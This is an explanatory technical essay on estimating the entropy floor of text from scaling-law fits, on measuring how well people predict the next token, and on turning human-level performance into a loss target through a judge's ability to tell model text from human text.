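Noise, the choice of equation and the choice of text can all change a fitted floor, so a range from a stated procedure is easier to defend than a single value. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a good worked example in their November 2026 paper on ensembles, which are groups of models that make predictions jointly. They needed a floor to calculate how much of the reducible loss an ensemble removes.

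### Fitting one floor to five model families

The text came from the August 2026 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues kept long English prose from pages dated between June and August, and only one page from each group of websites. They scored the models on the same 96 passages of up to 1,024 tokens, measuring loss in nats per byte. They ignored the first 64 tokens of each passage, where a model has little context.

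The fit uses five families of public models: Pythia, Qwen, Delphi and two DataDecide families, one trained on C4 and the other on Dolma, a mixture of web pages, books and code. It has 28 data points, each the average loss of at least two models of about the same size. A separate floor for each family would be nearly worthless. Pythia contributes only three points, for example, and a curve with three constants can pass through three points exactly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore assumed that all five families approach the same floor on this text, and fitted

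L = E + A/N^α + c/N^γ

The last term is the loss from disagreement among the models in a group. They could measure it without knowing the floor, so they fitted c and γ first and then held them fixed. That leaves 11 free constants: the shared E, plus an A and an α for each family. The best fit has E = 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.458 bits.

To find out which other floors are plausible, they used profiling. They held E at a candidate value, refitted the other ten constants, recorded the squared error, and repeated this for many candidates. Without the refitting, a different floor would look much worse than it is, because the amplitudes and exponents couldn't adjust to it.

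They kept every floor whose error was within 26% of the minimum, a margin that comes from a standard statistical test at the 95% level. The margin is wide because fitting 11 constants to 28 points leaves only 17 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. The floors they kept ranged from 0.260 to 0.352 nats per byte.

The last step uses the fact that any model's loss on unfamiliar text is an upper bound on the entropy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had the lowest loss on the August passages, 0.3337 nats per byte, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cut the range off there. They repeated the procedure on 96 passages from C4, which date from 2019:

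| | August 2026 text, nats per byte | August 2026 text, bits per byte | C4, nats per byte | C4, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting floor | 0.317 | 0.458 | 0.385 | 0.556 |
| Range from profiling | 0.260 to 0.352 | 0.375 to 0.508 | 0.320 to 0.425 | 0.461 to 0.613 |
| Lowest measured loss | 0.334 | 0.481 | 0.417 | 0.602 |
| Range after the cap | 0.260 to 0.334 | 0.375 to 0.481 | 0.320 to 0.417 | 0.461 to 0.602 |

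On the August text, the cap removes about the top fifth of the range. The cap is still loose, because a floor of 0.334 would mean that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base already predicts web text as well as possible, which is hard to believe. All the models tested were open, and a stronger closed model would probably lower the cap further. No similar limit raises the bottom of the range, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base could still reduce its loss by 22%.

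### What the range leaves out

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the result a sensitivity range and warn against reading it as a full 95% interval. The statistical test assumes that errors are independent and equal in size, an assumption they don't expect to hold exactly. The range also doesn't account for errors in the disagreement terms or the effects of random seeds and passage choice.

Assuming a shared floor is a further weakness, because the five families were trained on different text, and a mismatch between training and test text raises the loss that a family approaches. The equation also has no term for limited data, so some of the loss caused by limited data can be counted as part of the floor. Both problems would tend to make the estimate too high.

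The choice of equation may affect the estimate most. The extra exponent lowered E by 0.61 nats per token on Meta's grid, or roughly 0.12 to 0.15 nats per byte, which is about twice the width of the whole range. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared their equation with one that has a single power law for model size. The two predicted losses about equally well, but the comparison held the floor fixed in most cases, so it provides little evidence of how far changing the equation would move the floor.

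A wide range is still useful if a conclusion holds throughout it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' main claim is that ensembles recover a growing share of the reducible loss as models get larger. For each public model family, they calculated the floor below which this trend would reverse. These thresholds were between 0.144 and 0.204 nats per byte, all below the bottom of the range, so the claim holds throughout the range.

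Their estimate of the size at which two models together predict better than one model twice as large, trained on the same data, is much less certain. For Pythia, moving the floor from one end of the range to the other changes this size from 2.9 trillion parameters per model to 1.6 quadrillion, a factor of about 550. Reporting only the result for the best-fitting floor would have hidden this uncertainty.

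### A floor that models have already beaten

The cap also rules out a floor used elsewhere in the same paper. For one comparison on C4, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used an older extrapolated floor of 0.4365 nats per byte. But GLM-4.5-Base, another open Chinese model, scores 0.4174 on the C4 passages, and the older DeepSeek-V3-Base scores 0.4304. A forecaster who trusted the old floor would have concluded that no amount of compute could achieve either score. The new fit's range for C4 excludes 0.4365 even before the cap is applied.

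The old value could still be correct if GLM-4.5-Base memorised some of the text. The C4 passages have been public for years, so recent models may have trained on them. If GLM-4.5-Base would have scored exactly 0.4365 without memorisation, having memorised 4.4% of the text would explain its result. If it would have scored 0.46, it would need to have memorised about 9%.

The scores on the August text are a partial check for memorisation of C4. GLM-4.5-Base beats DeepSeek-V3-Base by 0.013 nats per byte on both collections, so it doesn't seem to have benefited more than DeepSeek-V3-Base from having seen C4. But its lead over the smaller Qwen2.5-72B is 0.062 on C4 and only 0.043 on the August text. This could be because the larger models memorised some of C4, or because broad knowledge helps more on C4 than on the August text. Memorisation may therefore explain part of the low scores, but we can't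 tell how much from these figures.

This uncertainty is the main reason to use recent text. A cap based on memorised passages might exclude the true floor, and a model can't have memorised text that appeared after its training ended. The August collection only approximates such text, because a date on a page doesn't prove when someone wrote it, and new pages contain old quotations and boilerplate.

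Recent text may also differ in other ways. Every model tested on both collections had a 15% to 18% lower loss on the August text. One possible reason is that language models wrote some of it, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues didn't test. A loss on one collection therefore can't be used as an upper bound on the floor for the other. This also means nobody outside DeepMind can properly apply this check to the Chinchilla floor, because the company never released the text used to estimate it.

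### Predicting larger runs

Another way to test a fitted law is to predict the loss of a much larger model before training it. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described fitting a power law plus a constant to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fit accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. OpenAI didn't publish the value of the constant.

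Delphi is a more open example. The model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* reports a pre-registered forecast of the final loss for the suite's largest run, which had 25 billion parameters and used 10²³ FLOP. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, although it was based on runs that used at most about a three-hundredth of that compute.

*Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for this run and six others of at least 10²¹ FLOP. Marin's forecasts missed by 0.018 nats on average, while a Chinchilla equation fitted to the 81 smaller runs missed by 0.149. Delphi is also one of the four suites on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits gave very different forecasts. Marin's success shows that someone can choose a law that forecasts well, but the small runs alone aren't enough to identify that law.

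For a newer run, Marin fixed the floor at 1.5 nats and fitted only the amplitude and exponent. This is a reasonable way to forecast loss, but even if the forecast were perfect, 1.5 would still be an assumption rather than an estimate of the floor.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) shows that a scaling fit can forecast loss fairly well and still constrain the floor only loosely. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked tokens and routes its predictions through concepts that people can understand. Fits to smaller models predicted a loss of 2.61 nats per token, and the actual loss was 2.72. A power law without a constant predicted 2.25, so including a floor clearly helped. But the fitted floor was 1.94, with a 90% interval from about 0.14 to 2.47. It also isn't a floor for ordinary next-token loss, because Madsen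 and colleagues measured an upper bound on the loss, as is usual for models that fill in masked tokens.

They also trained ordinary next-token models with and without the concept layer. Adding the layer lowered the fitted floor for the same text from 1.86 to 1.19. This drop is very unlikely to mean that the text is a third more predictable than it seemed.

A larger run can still provide evidence about the floor. The two earlier one-variable laws, with floors of 1.8 and 1.7, nearly coincide over the fitted range, but at 300 times the largest fitted run they predict losses of 1.876 and 1.838, a difference of 0.038. A forecast as accurate as Marin's best could distinguish the two laws, but an error of 0.11, like Steerling's, would be too large.

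This works only if the equation is right and the other floors are tested fairly. After measuring the large run, the researcher should return to the profile, refit the other constants at each candidate floor with the new run included, and discard the floors that no longer fit. Uslu and colleagues forecast their larger particle-physics runs accurately, but many different floors had fitted the smaller runs. Each of those floors would have to be tested on the larger runs to learn which ones can be ruled out.

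Held-out runs are a better test of whether a law needs a floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted laws with two, three and five constants to Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and tested them on models of up to 12 billion. Laws with more constants fit the small models better. On the large models, adding a floor as the third constant reduced the error, but going to five constants raised it again. How far the fit is extrapolated also matters. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), forecasts of bits per byte from compute became inaccurate once enough models were left out of the fit.

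### Taking the exponent from language statistics

The floor and the exponent can compensate for each other, so measuring the exponent independently would narrow the range for the floor. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* derives the exponent for training data from two properties of text.

The first is how quickly longer contexts help. As in the modern version of Hilberg's conjecture, the entropy of the next token after n tokens exceeds the entropy rate, here written H∞, by an amount proportional to n^−g. The second is how quickly correlations fade, with the strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falling as n^−b. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√D. A model can therefore learn to use context only up to the distance where the correlation sinks to that level, which grows as D^(1/(2b)). Putting this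 distance into the first formula gives

L − H∞ ∝ D^(−g/(2b))

If b were 1 and g were 0.3, quadrupling the data would double the usable context and remove 19% of the reducible loss. The derivation assumes that models learn to use shorter contexts quickly enough that most of the remaining loss comes from longer context they can't yet use.

The measured value of g was 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT models, and 0.265 ± 0.016 for Wikipedia articles. The learning curves of small transformers trained on these datasets closely followed the predicted slopes, especially with longer contexts, even though the formula has no constants fitted to those curves.

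But it helps much less with estimating the floor than it might seem. H∞ remains an unknown in the formula. In the one-variable example, lowering the exponent from 0.2 to 0.1575 moved the floor by 0.1, so the 6% uncertainty in g for Wikipedia alone would move the floor by about 0.03. The formula also gives no exponent for model size, which would still have to come from the training runs.

Measuring g requires an assumption about H∞, the floor it is meant to help estimate. The value of g comes from fitting a power law to the early part of the curve of loss against context length. The combined plots treat the entropy itself as proportional to n^−g, which is accurate only if H∞ is negligible over that range. If H∞ is substantial, the entropy above it would fall proportionally faster, and g would be larger. The theory therefore helps predict how loss falls with more data over the tested range,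 but it doesn't yet provide an independent estimate of the floor.

### A checklist for published floors

- Identify the text, its date, the context length and the unit.
- Look for a model with a lower loss on the same text and at the same context length. If there is one, either the floor is too high or the model has memorised some of the text.
- Find out whether the floor was an output of the fit or an assumption, like Marin's 1.5.
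- Compare the floor with the lowest loss in the fit. The largest Delphi models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted averaged 0.446 nats per byte, so even their careful estimate of 0.317 is a long extrapolation.
- Look for a range from refitting at other floors, and check what the refits held constant.
- See how far the floor moves under another plausible equation, such as one that couples model size and data.
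- Count a successful forecast as evidence for the floor only if refits with other floors failed to match the same run.

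## Measuring how well people predict the next token

Researchers can't get the human prediction loss from scaling curves, so they have to measure it on people. Calculating the loss requires the probability a person gave to the token that came next. Since the person doesn't know that token in advance, they would have to give a probability to every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so at one second per token, a single prediction would take about 14 hours.

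Cover and King's bettors found even 27 characters a lot to bet on. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) returns to Shannon's guessing game because putting a percentage on each character "severely strains human participants". It adds that the percentages people state probably differ from the probabilities their brains use, since people have no conscious access to how their brains calculate them.

### Guessing the most likely token

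Shlegeris and colleagues first asked 60 people only for their best guess, in an online game that paid $30 an hour. Some players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the others came from a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. Each player started on a random passage from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, typed the token they thought most likely to come next, then saw the real one before guessing again. Players could not enter invisible tokens such as line breaks, so the researchers excluded those positions, which were 6.3% of the total.

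The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. The 38 people who made at least 50 guesses got 30% right. GPT-3 got 56% on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, was more accurate than every player.

Some of the test pages may have been in the open models' training data. To see how much that could help, Shlegeris and colleagues scored three models on the Pile, comparing passages from its training set with held-out ones:

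| Model | Right first guesses, held-out text | Right first guesses, training text | Perplexity, held-out text | Perplexity, training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48.3% | 48.1% | 29.3 | 22.8 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 54.7% | 54.5% | 17.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-J-6B | 58.0% | 57.9% | 12.5 | 9.6 |

A perplexity of 29.3 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 29 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was lower on the training text, but the difference was smaller than the error bars. Accuracy was practically the same on both, so memorisation can't explain why the models predicted so much better than people.

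Other experiments gave similar scores for people. Shlegeris and colleagues cite Goldstein and colleagues (2022), who found that a group of 50 people correctly predicted 28% of the next words in a podcast transcript, while GPT-2 predicted 36%. In a 1997 experiment, eight people correctly filled in 26% of missing words, even though they could also see the words after each gap.

First guesses, like the guess counts in Shannon's game, don't record confidence, so they don't determine a loss. Suppose two people always name the same token and are right 30% of the time, but one is always 30% confident and the other is always 90% confident. If the loss only scores whether the guess was right, it is 0.88 bits per token for the first person and 2.37 for the second.

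### Turning comparisons into a loss

The second experiment was an attempt to measure the loss itself. Fifty-four people from the same two groups took part. In each round, the player read the opening of a web page, up to 120 tokens long, and saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). The player then estimated the probability that a given candidate was the real one, choosing from 11 values from 1% to 99%. Nineteen people finished a set of 40 questions and 11 finished a set of 80, for a total of 1,640 comparisons.

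Write h(x) for the probability a person gives to token x in some context, and y for the token that really came next. The loss depends on h(y), but asking about y alone would give away the answer. A comparison doesn't. Someone who says 80% for x against y thinks x is four times as likely, so each answer gives a ratio, r(x, y) = h(x)/h(y). A person's probabilities add up to 1, so summing the ratios over the whole vocabulary gives

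Σ r(x, y) = Σ h(x)/h(y) = 1/h(y)

This would still take 50,000 questions per prediction. Most of those tokens contribute almost nothing to the sum, so Shlegeris and colleagues used importance sampling, which means asking mainly about the likely ones and correcting for the uneven choice. GPT-2 proposes each token x with its own probability, g(x). Dividing each ratio by g(x) makes the average over GPT-2's proposals equal to the full sum. Multiplying both sides by g(y) then gives

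g(y)/h(y) = average of [g(y)/g(x)] × r(x, y), with x drawn from GPT-2

The logarithm of the left side is the person's loss on this token minus GPT-2's. Averaging that difference over many prompts and adding GPT-2's known loss gives the human prediction loss.

Here is the calculation for the sentence "She poured the", when "tea" is the real next word:

| Candidate x | GPT-2's probability | Person's probability | Ratio r(x, tea) | Ratio × g(tea)/g(x) |
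|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| milk | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| paint | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Weighting the last column by how often GPT-2 proposes each word gives an average of 1.25, matching 0.5/0.4. Its logarithm is 0.32 bits, so the person's loss on this word is 0.32 bits higher than GPT-2's. If the person agreed with GPT-2 exactly, every entry in the last column would be 1 and a single draw would be enough. This is why the method estimates the difference from GPT-2 rather than h(y) directly.

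There is a catch in telling players that a model generated one of the candidates. A player who thought GPT-2's predictions were perfect would have no way to tell the two apart and should answer 50% every time, which would say nothing about h. Shlegeris and colleagues fixed this with a weighted score. A player who gives x a probability of p earns g(x) log p if x is real, and g(y) log(1 − p) if y is real. In the player's eyes, the chance that x is real and GPT-2 generated y is proportional to h(x)g(y), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to h(y)g(x). After multiplying chances by rewards, both cases contain the factor g(x)g(y), so the player should maximise

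h(x) log p + h(y) log(1 − p)

The best answer is p = h(x)/(h(x) + h(y)), whatever the player thinks of GPT-2. The measurement assumes that people play optimally, which Shlegeris and colleagues call questionable. Some players found the scoring hard to understand.

### Bias, noise and the result

With few draws, the estimated loss is too low on average. If GPT-2 proposes only one word in the tea example, the estimated difference is 0 bits three-quarters of the time and 1 bit otherwise, which averages to 0.25 bits, below the true 0.32. The shortfall is larger when people find a token plausible but GPT-2 almost never proposes it, because the average over a few draws usually misses that token's very large contribution.

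Shlegeris and colleagues had about 10 human draws per prompt. To measure the estimator's bias, they ran it on two models whose losses they knew. With about 40 draws per prompt, its estimate for a 14-million-parameter model was up to 0.5 bits too low. That model's true loss was 1.3 bits above GPT-2 small's. The bias for people was presumably at least as large, because there were fewer draws and people probably differ more from GPT-2 than that model does.

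Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose players make ten comparisons for a prompt, each with a candidate that GPT-2 finds exactly as likely as the real token. If players give the real token 90% in all ten, the average ratio is 1/9. Changing one answer to 1% raises the average to 10, which adds 6.5 bits to the estimated loss on that prompt. The method also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities in a given context, so one player's mistake raises the estimated loss of a hypothetical average person.

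The noise is also considerable, because the comparisons cover only 120 pairs of a context and a real next token, and loss varies greatly from token to token. The published error bars include this source of noise but not the bias.

Even so, people did worse than GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters). The paper gives human perplexity only as a point on a chart and says there is no good way to measure it precisely. But it describes the gap between people and models as much larger than 0.5 bits. It also describes its GPT-2 perplexities as close to those in the table above. If GPT-2 small's perplexity was about 29, human perplexity was probably above 40.

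Shlegeris and colleagues made their conclusions more cautious between versions. In 2022 they wrote that people were worse than even the 14-million-parameter model at comparing tokens. In the 2024 revision they claimed only that people were worse than GPT-2 small. They also wrote that some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but that even the best were very unlikely to beat much larger models. The abstract names GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large as models that outperform people, although GPT-Neo was in the first-guess test and the perplexity test used versions of GPT-2 smaller than GPT-2-large.

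### Objections to the human baseline

One limitation is that the players were beginners. People who call a Go program superhuman are comparing it with professionals who have trained since childhood. Shlegeris and colleagues have only limited evidence on how much practice helps. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy was between 26% and 32%, no better than average. So players don't improve quickly, but results after five hours are weak evidence about what a year of practice would do.

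Players also had to guess in GPT-2's tokens, which often split words in odd places. The website rejected strings that weren't tokens, but this didn't show players where the splits fall. The gap between people and models in first-guess accuracy narrows considerably if only whole-word tokens, 62% of the total, are counted. Shlegeris and colleagues aren't sure why. Tokenization may have been the problem, but the filter also removes many rare names, which models know much better than people do. In the perplexity test, where players didn't have to produce a token, keeping only the 84 of 120 cases with a whole word didn't change the conclusions.

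Players in the perplexity test had little incentive to do well, since they got a flat $15 for 120 rounds, about half an hour's work. A careless player could have made the average much worse. To check this, Shlegeris and colleagues recalculated the results 100 times, each time leaving out a random half of the players. Human perplexity stayed above the models', so a few bad players don't explain the result. The check doesn't rule out poor calibration among most players, and the researchers accept that poor calibration probably accounts for part of the high human perplexity.

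The 11 fixed probabilities may have hurt people's performance as well, since nobody could answer 99.9%. Shlegeris and colleagues rounded the models' answers to the same options and then to coarser ones. The coarser rounding made the models much worse but hardly affected people, which suggests that people's answers contained little fine detail.

Perhaps the most important objection is that language models train on far more text than a person encounters. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge that predicting web text can require more knowledge than a person could remember. They see this as part of the finding, because researchers who study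 a model's internals should expect the model to know things about the text that the researchers don't.

The earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues allows a rough comparison on more equal terms, because the models were trained on only 200 million tokens of web text. The best loss with standard training was 3.75 nats per token, or 1.2 bits per character at 4.5 characters per token. This is only slightly better than the 1.3 bits per character of Cover and King's bettors. The texts were different, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that most of the gap between people and current models comes from the amount of text the models were trained on rather than from a better way of learning from the same text.

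How much this matters depends on what the number is for. A comparison of learning ability should equalise the data that people and models have learned from. Someone who wants to mark human prediction loss on a scaling curve needs only the loss, even if the comparison with models is unfair.

### Where the perplexity of 12 comes from

The claim in the 2020 forum thread that people were well ahead of GPT-3 relied on a very different human figure, a perplexity of 12. That figure comes from *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (Shen, Oualil and colleagues, 2017), a study in which no one was asked to predict anything.

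Shen and colleagues took 400 newspaper sentences, kept the first eight words of each, and had 24 language models complete them by always choosing the most probable next word. Then 288 people rated the completions and the original sentences online, from 0 ("clearly unhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"). Each model's score was the number of 3s divided by the number of 0s. The original sentences scored 7.95. The best model, a recurrent network with a perplexity of 33.6 per word, scored 3.51. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the scores and the logarithm of perplexity, and extended it until it reached 7.95, at a perplexity of 12.

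This is the perplexity at which a model's short completions would supposedly look as natural as newspaper prose. It isn't the human prediction loss and could be far lower, because writing is a different task from predicting.

Shlegeris and colleagues reject the figure mainly because of the extrapolation. They think the other flaw, that the human and GPT-3 numbers came from different texts, matters little in practice. The ratings support their doubts about the extrapolation, since a model with a perplexity of 35.9 scored only 1.54 while one with a perplexity of 45.3 scored 2.39. The cubic curve explains 95% of the variation within the data, but with so much scatter among the best models, it could take very different paths beyond them.

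Shen and colleagues called the work preliminary and saw some support for their result in Shannon's lower bound on the entropy of English. They put that bound at 0.648 bits per character, which gives a perplexity of 11.8 for words of 5.5 characters. But Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits per character, converted the same way, gives 142.

Shlegeris and colleagues are similarly sceptical of OpenAI's figure of 1 to 2 for human perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words that people can guess only from a broad context. OpenAI cited no source for the figure.

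### What people expect in unfinished sentences

Psychologists can get next-word probabilities from people without asking them to estimate any. In the cloze task, many people each type one word to continue an unfinished sentence, and the share who type a given word is its cloze probability.

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared Pythia models with an existing set of 3,085 sentence openings, each with at least 100 human responses. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common responses were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had a similar list but gave the popular answers much lower probabilities. It assigned only about 25% probability to words that 75% of people typed.

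This might be partly because the model gives some probability to words that nobody would type as the last word of a sentence, such as an adjective. But when Jacobs and Grobol divided the model's probability among only the words people had given, it still mostly gave the popular ones too little. *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* had found the same problem in older models, especially for words that carry the content of a sentence.

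People would predict some kinds of text better than the model does. If a text consisted of whatever a random person would say next, the crowd's answers would be the true probabilities, and the model would have a positive KL divergence from them. Web pages differ from such a text because their authors know things the reader doesn't. Most of the openings in the cloze data are self-contained sentences of seven to ten words.

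Could cloze responses to real text provide a human prediction loss? The Provo dataset looks promising, because it has about 40 responses for every word in 55 short passages from news, science magazines and fiction. The trouble is that often nobody types the word that really comes next. Its cloze probability is then zero and its loss is infinite. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, avoid this by smoothing the counts:

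P(word) = (number of people who typed it + 1) / (number of responses + V)

They chose V = 200 because it fitted reading times best, although other values did about as well. An estimate of human loss, however, would depend more on V than on how well people predict. With 40 responses and V = 200, a word that everyone typed gets a probability of 41/240 and a loss of 2.5 bits, when the loss should be close to zero. With V = 50 the loss would be 1.1 bits, and with V = 2,000 it would be 5.6 bits.

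Nair and Oh also found that GPT-2's probabilities predicted reading times better than cloze probabilities on four of six measures. The advantage disappeared when they replaced GPT-2's exact probabilities with counts from as many random samples as there were human responses. Some of what looks like poor human prediction in cloze data therefore comes from estimating probabilities from too few responses. More responses would help, but according to Oh and Linzen, reliably telling two improbable words apart would take many millions of participants.

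### What reading times reveal

People read predictable words faster, so reading speed contains information about predictions they can't put into words. Researchers test a model by checking how well its surprisal on each word, which is its loss on that word, predicts reading time.

Until about 2022, better language models gave better predictions of reading times, but then the relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen reproduced both trends with Pythia models of various sizes and amounts of training data, using self-paced reading times for stories and eye-tracking data for newspaper editorials. Past a certain point, models that are better at predicting text become worse at predicting reading times, because they assign high probability to words that people find hard. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports a similar decline for brain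 scans.

Oh and Linzen trace the difference to memory for facts and memory for the text itself. A large model can probably predict that "Tupelo" follows "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but most readers can't. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People predict them less accurately, and their reading doesn't speed up as much as it would if they remembered every word.

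*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models predict reading times that are too short for names and too long for function words such as "of". Knowing more names would lower a model's loss relative to people's, but the error on function words suggests that knowledge alone doesn't explain the gap between models and people.

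Which model best matches human readers depends on the measure, so the best match's loss can't simply be used as the human loss. For reading time, *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds the best match among models that behave as if they relied on counts of short word sequences. In the cloze data, the larger Pythia models agreed with people better, and short-sequence counts agreed with them only weakly. A model can also match the pattern of human surprise without matching its average level, which is what a loss measures.

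Readers can slow down for reasons other than surprise. "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion" misleads most readers until they reach "was". The US National Science Foundation summary *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* reports that people spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading after the confusing part of such sentences, while the largest prediction from any model was 29 milliseconds. The models predicted fairly well how long readers paused when they kept going forward. The rereading probably reflects readers repairing a wrong interpretation, and converting all of that time into surprisal would greatly overstate the human prediction loss.

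### Human and model losses in common units

The table converts the main figures at 4.5 characters per token, except that the figure from Shen and colleagues starts from words of 5.5 characters.

| Predictor | Text | Bits per character | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| People betting, Cover and King | Biography | About 1.3 | 58 |
| People guessing, Ren and colleagues, upper bound | Newspaper | 1.41 | 81 |
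| People comparing tokens, Shlegeris and colleagues | Web pages | Probably above 1.2 | Probably above 40 |
| Extrapolated from ratings, Shen and colleagues | Newspaper | 0.65 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | Web pages, August 2026 | 0.48 | 4.5 |

The three measurements of people agree fairly well, considering how different the methods are. The value from Shen and colleagues is the outlier, as expected, since it doesn't measure prediction. The gap between Cover and King's bettors and DeepSeek's model is about 0.8 bits per character, or 3.7 bits per token. On geometric average, the model gives the real next token about 13 times as much probability as a person does.

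Differences in the text could easily account for some of this gap. Shannon's range is for the entropy of English, and typical people's prediction loss is near or above the top of it. People are therefore further from the model than Zhong and colleagues imply when they describe model losses like their 0.9 bits per character on Reddit stories as comparable to the results of Shannon's game. The model also sees up to 1,024 tokens of context, far more than most of the human guessers had. On the other hand, Cover and King's alphabet had no capitals or punctuation, which made the task easier for people. The gap might shrink by half if people and the model had the same passages and context, but it is unlikely to vanish, because people did worse than GPT-2 small on the same web pages.

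### A better experiment

People and models should predict the same passages with the same context. The passages should be recent, so that no model has memorised them. The unit of prediction should be the whole word, with model probabilities added up over the tokens that spell it.

Players could type a few words of their own and put a percentage on each, which avoids giving them hints. The remaining probability would be split among other words using a fixed table of word frequencies. Every word then has a probability, so the loss can be calculated directly, without a generator model or importance sampling. This method somewhat overstates people's loss, because they know more about the remaining words than the table reflects. For example, if a player leaves 60% for other words and the real one has a share of 0.01% in the table, the loss is 14 bits. The result would be an upper bound on the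 loss the person could achieve with more time.

Participants should first practice for many hours with feedback, and their pay should then depend on the logarithm of the probability they give to the actual next word. If their 90% guesses are right only 70% of the time, researchers can correct for this separately by estimating the adjustment from half of the data and applying it to the other half. The drop in loss would show how much of the human disadvantage comes from poor calibration.

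The sample also has to be much larger than 120 positions. If losses have a standard deviation of 4 bits per word, which is only a guess, 120 independent positions give a standard error of 0.37 bits and 2,000 give 0.09 bits. Running a model of known loss through the same interface, as Shlegeris and colleagues did, would catch errors in the method.

None of this would explain why people predict worse than models. Nair and Oh want timed versions of the cloze task, because an untimed one lets people reflect in a way they don't while reading. Oh and Linzen propose recording reading times for sentences about real people and places, then asking readers which of the facts they already knew. They also suggest using stories that mention a short list of items and return to it later, varying the length of the list and the amount of text in between. The same materials could be used in a betting game to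 measure how much of the human loss comes from missing knowledge and how much from forgetting.

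## Turning human-level performance into a loss target

A forecaster can mark "human-level" on a scaling curve at the human prediction loss, at the entropy floor, or at the point slightly above the floor where a judge can't tell the model's text from human text within a given length. The table gives a rough value for each, taking the replicated Chinchilla estimate of 1.817 nats per token as the floor. The human prediction loss was measured on different text, but it is so far above the floor that the difference in text hardly matters.

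| Meaning of human-level | Loss, nats per token | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts text as well as a person | Probably above 3.7 | Less than GPT-2 small used |
| A judge needs 10,000 tokens to recognise its text | About 1.826 | Finite, but far more than Chinchilla used |
| Predicts text perfectly | 1.817 | Infinite |

The human prediction loss is the right target for questions about prediction itself, but it is useless for forecasting when AI could do people's work. Shlegeris and colleagues found that GPT-2 small already predicts web text better than people do, yet it could do almost none of that work. The entropy floor doesn't work as a forecasting target either, because no model with finite compute reaches it. That leaves the middle row, which comes from Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach.

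They define a model's k-performance as the average amount of its output (measured in tokens for text) that a judge needs to distinguish it reliably from a human expert's. Their example is a chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves relative to a grandmaster. Most games end well before that, so a grandmaster usually couldn't identify the program from a single game, and it presumably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

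### How much text an ideal judge needs

Suppose a judge knows both the true probabilities of human text, p, and the model's probabilities, q. The judge starts at even odds that a person rather than the model wrote the text, and multiplies those odds by p/q after reading each token. In the earlier example, "tea" has a true probability of 1/2 and the worse predictor gives it 1/4, so seeing "tea" doubles the odds of a human author. Seeing "paint" halves them, because its true probability is 1/4 and the predictor gives it 1/2.

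Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If a person wrote the text, the average evidence per token is

Σ p log (p/q)

which is the KL divergence, the same quantity that separates a model's loss from the entropy. A lower loss therefore means that each token gives the judge less evidence.

The judge stops at 90% confidence, when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction. In natural logarithms, that is ±2.197. A judge who stops there is right 90% of the time, so the average evidence in favour of the correct answer is

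0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197 = 1.76 nats

The statistician Abraham Wald, who studied this kind of test in the 1940s, showed that the average total evidence equals the average number of tokens times the average evidence per token. Therefore

k ≈ 1.76 ÷ KL divergence

At 99% confidence, the constant is 4.50, so the judge needs about 2.6 times as much text.

In the tea example, the KL divergence is 0.25 bits, or 0.173 nats, so the formula gives about 10 words. The actual average is 14, because the evidence comes only in whole doublings and halvings of the odds, and the judge has to wait for a net four doublings, or odds of 16 to 1. The formula assumes the judge stops almost exactly at the threshold, which is reasonable when each token carries very little evidence.

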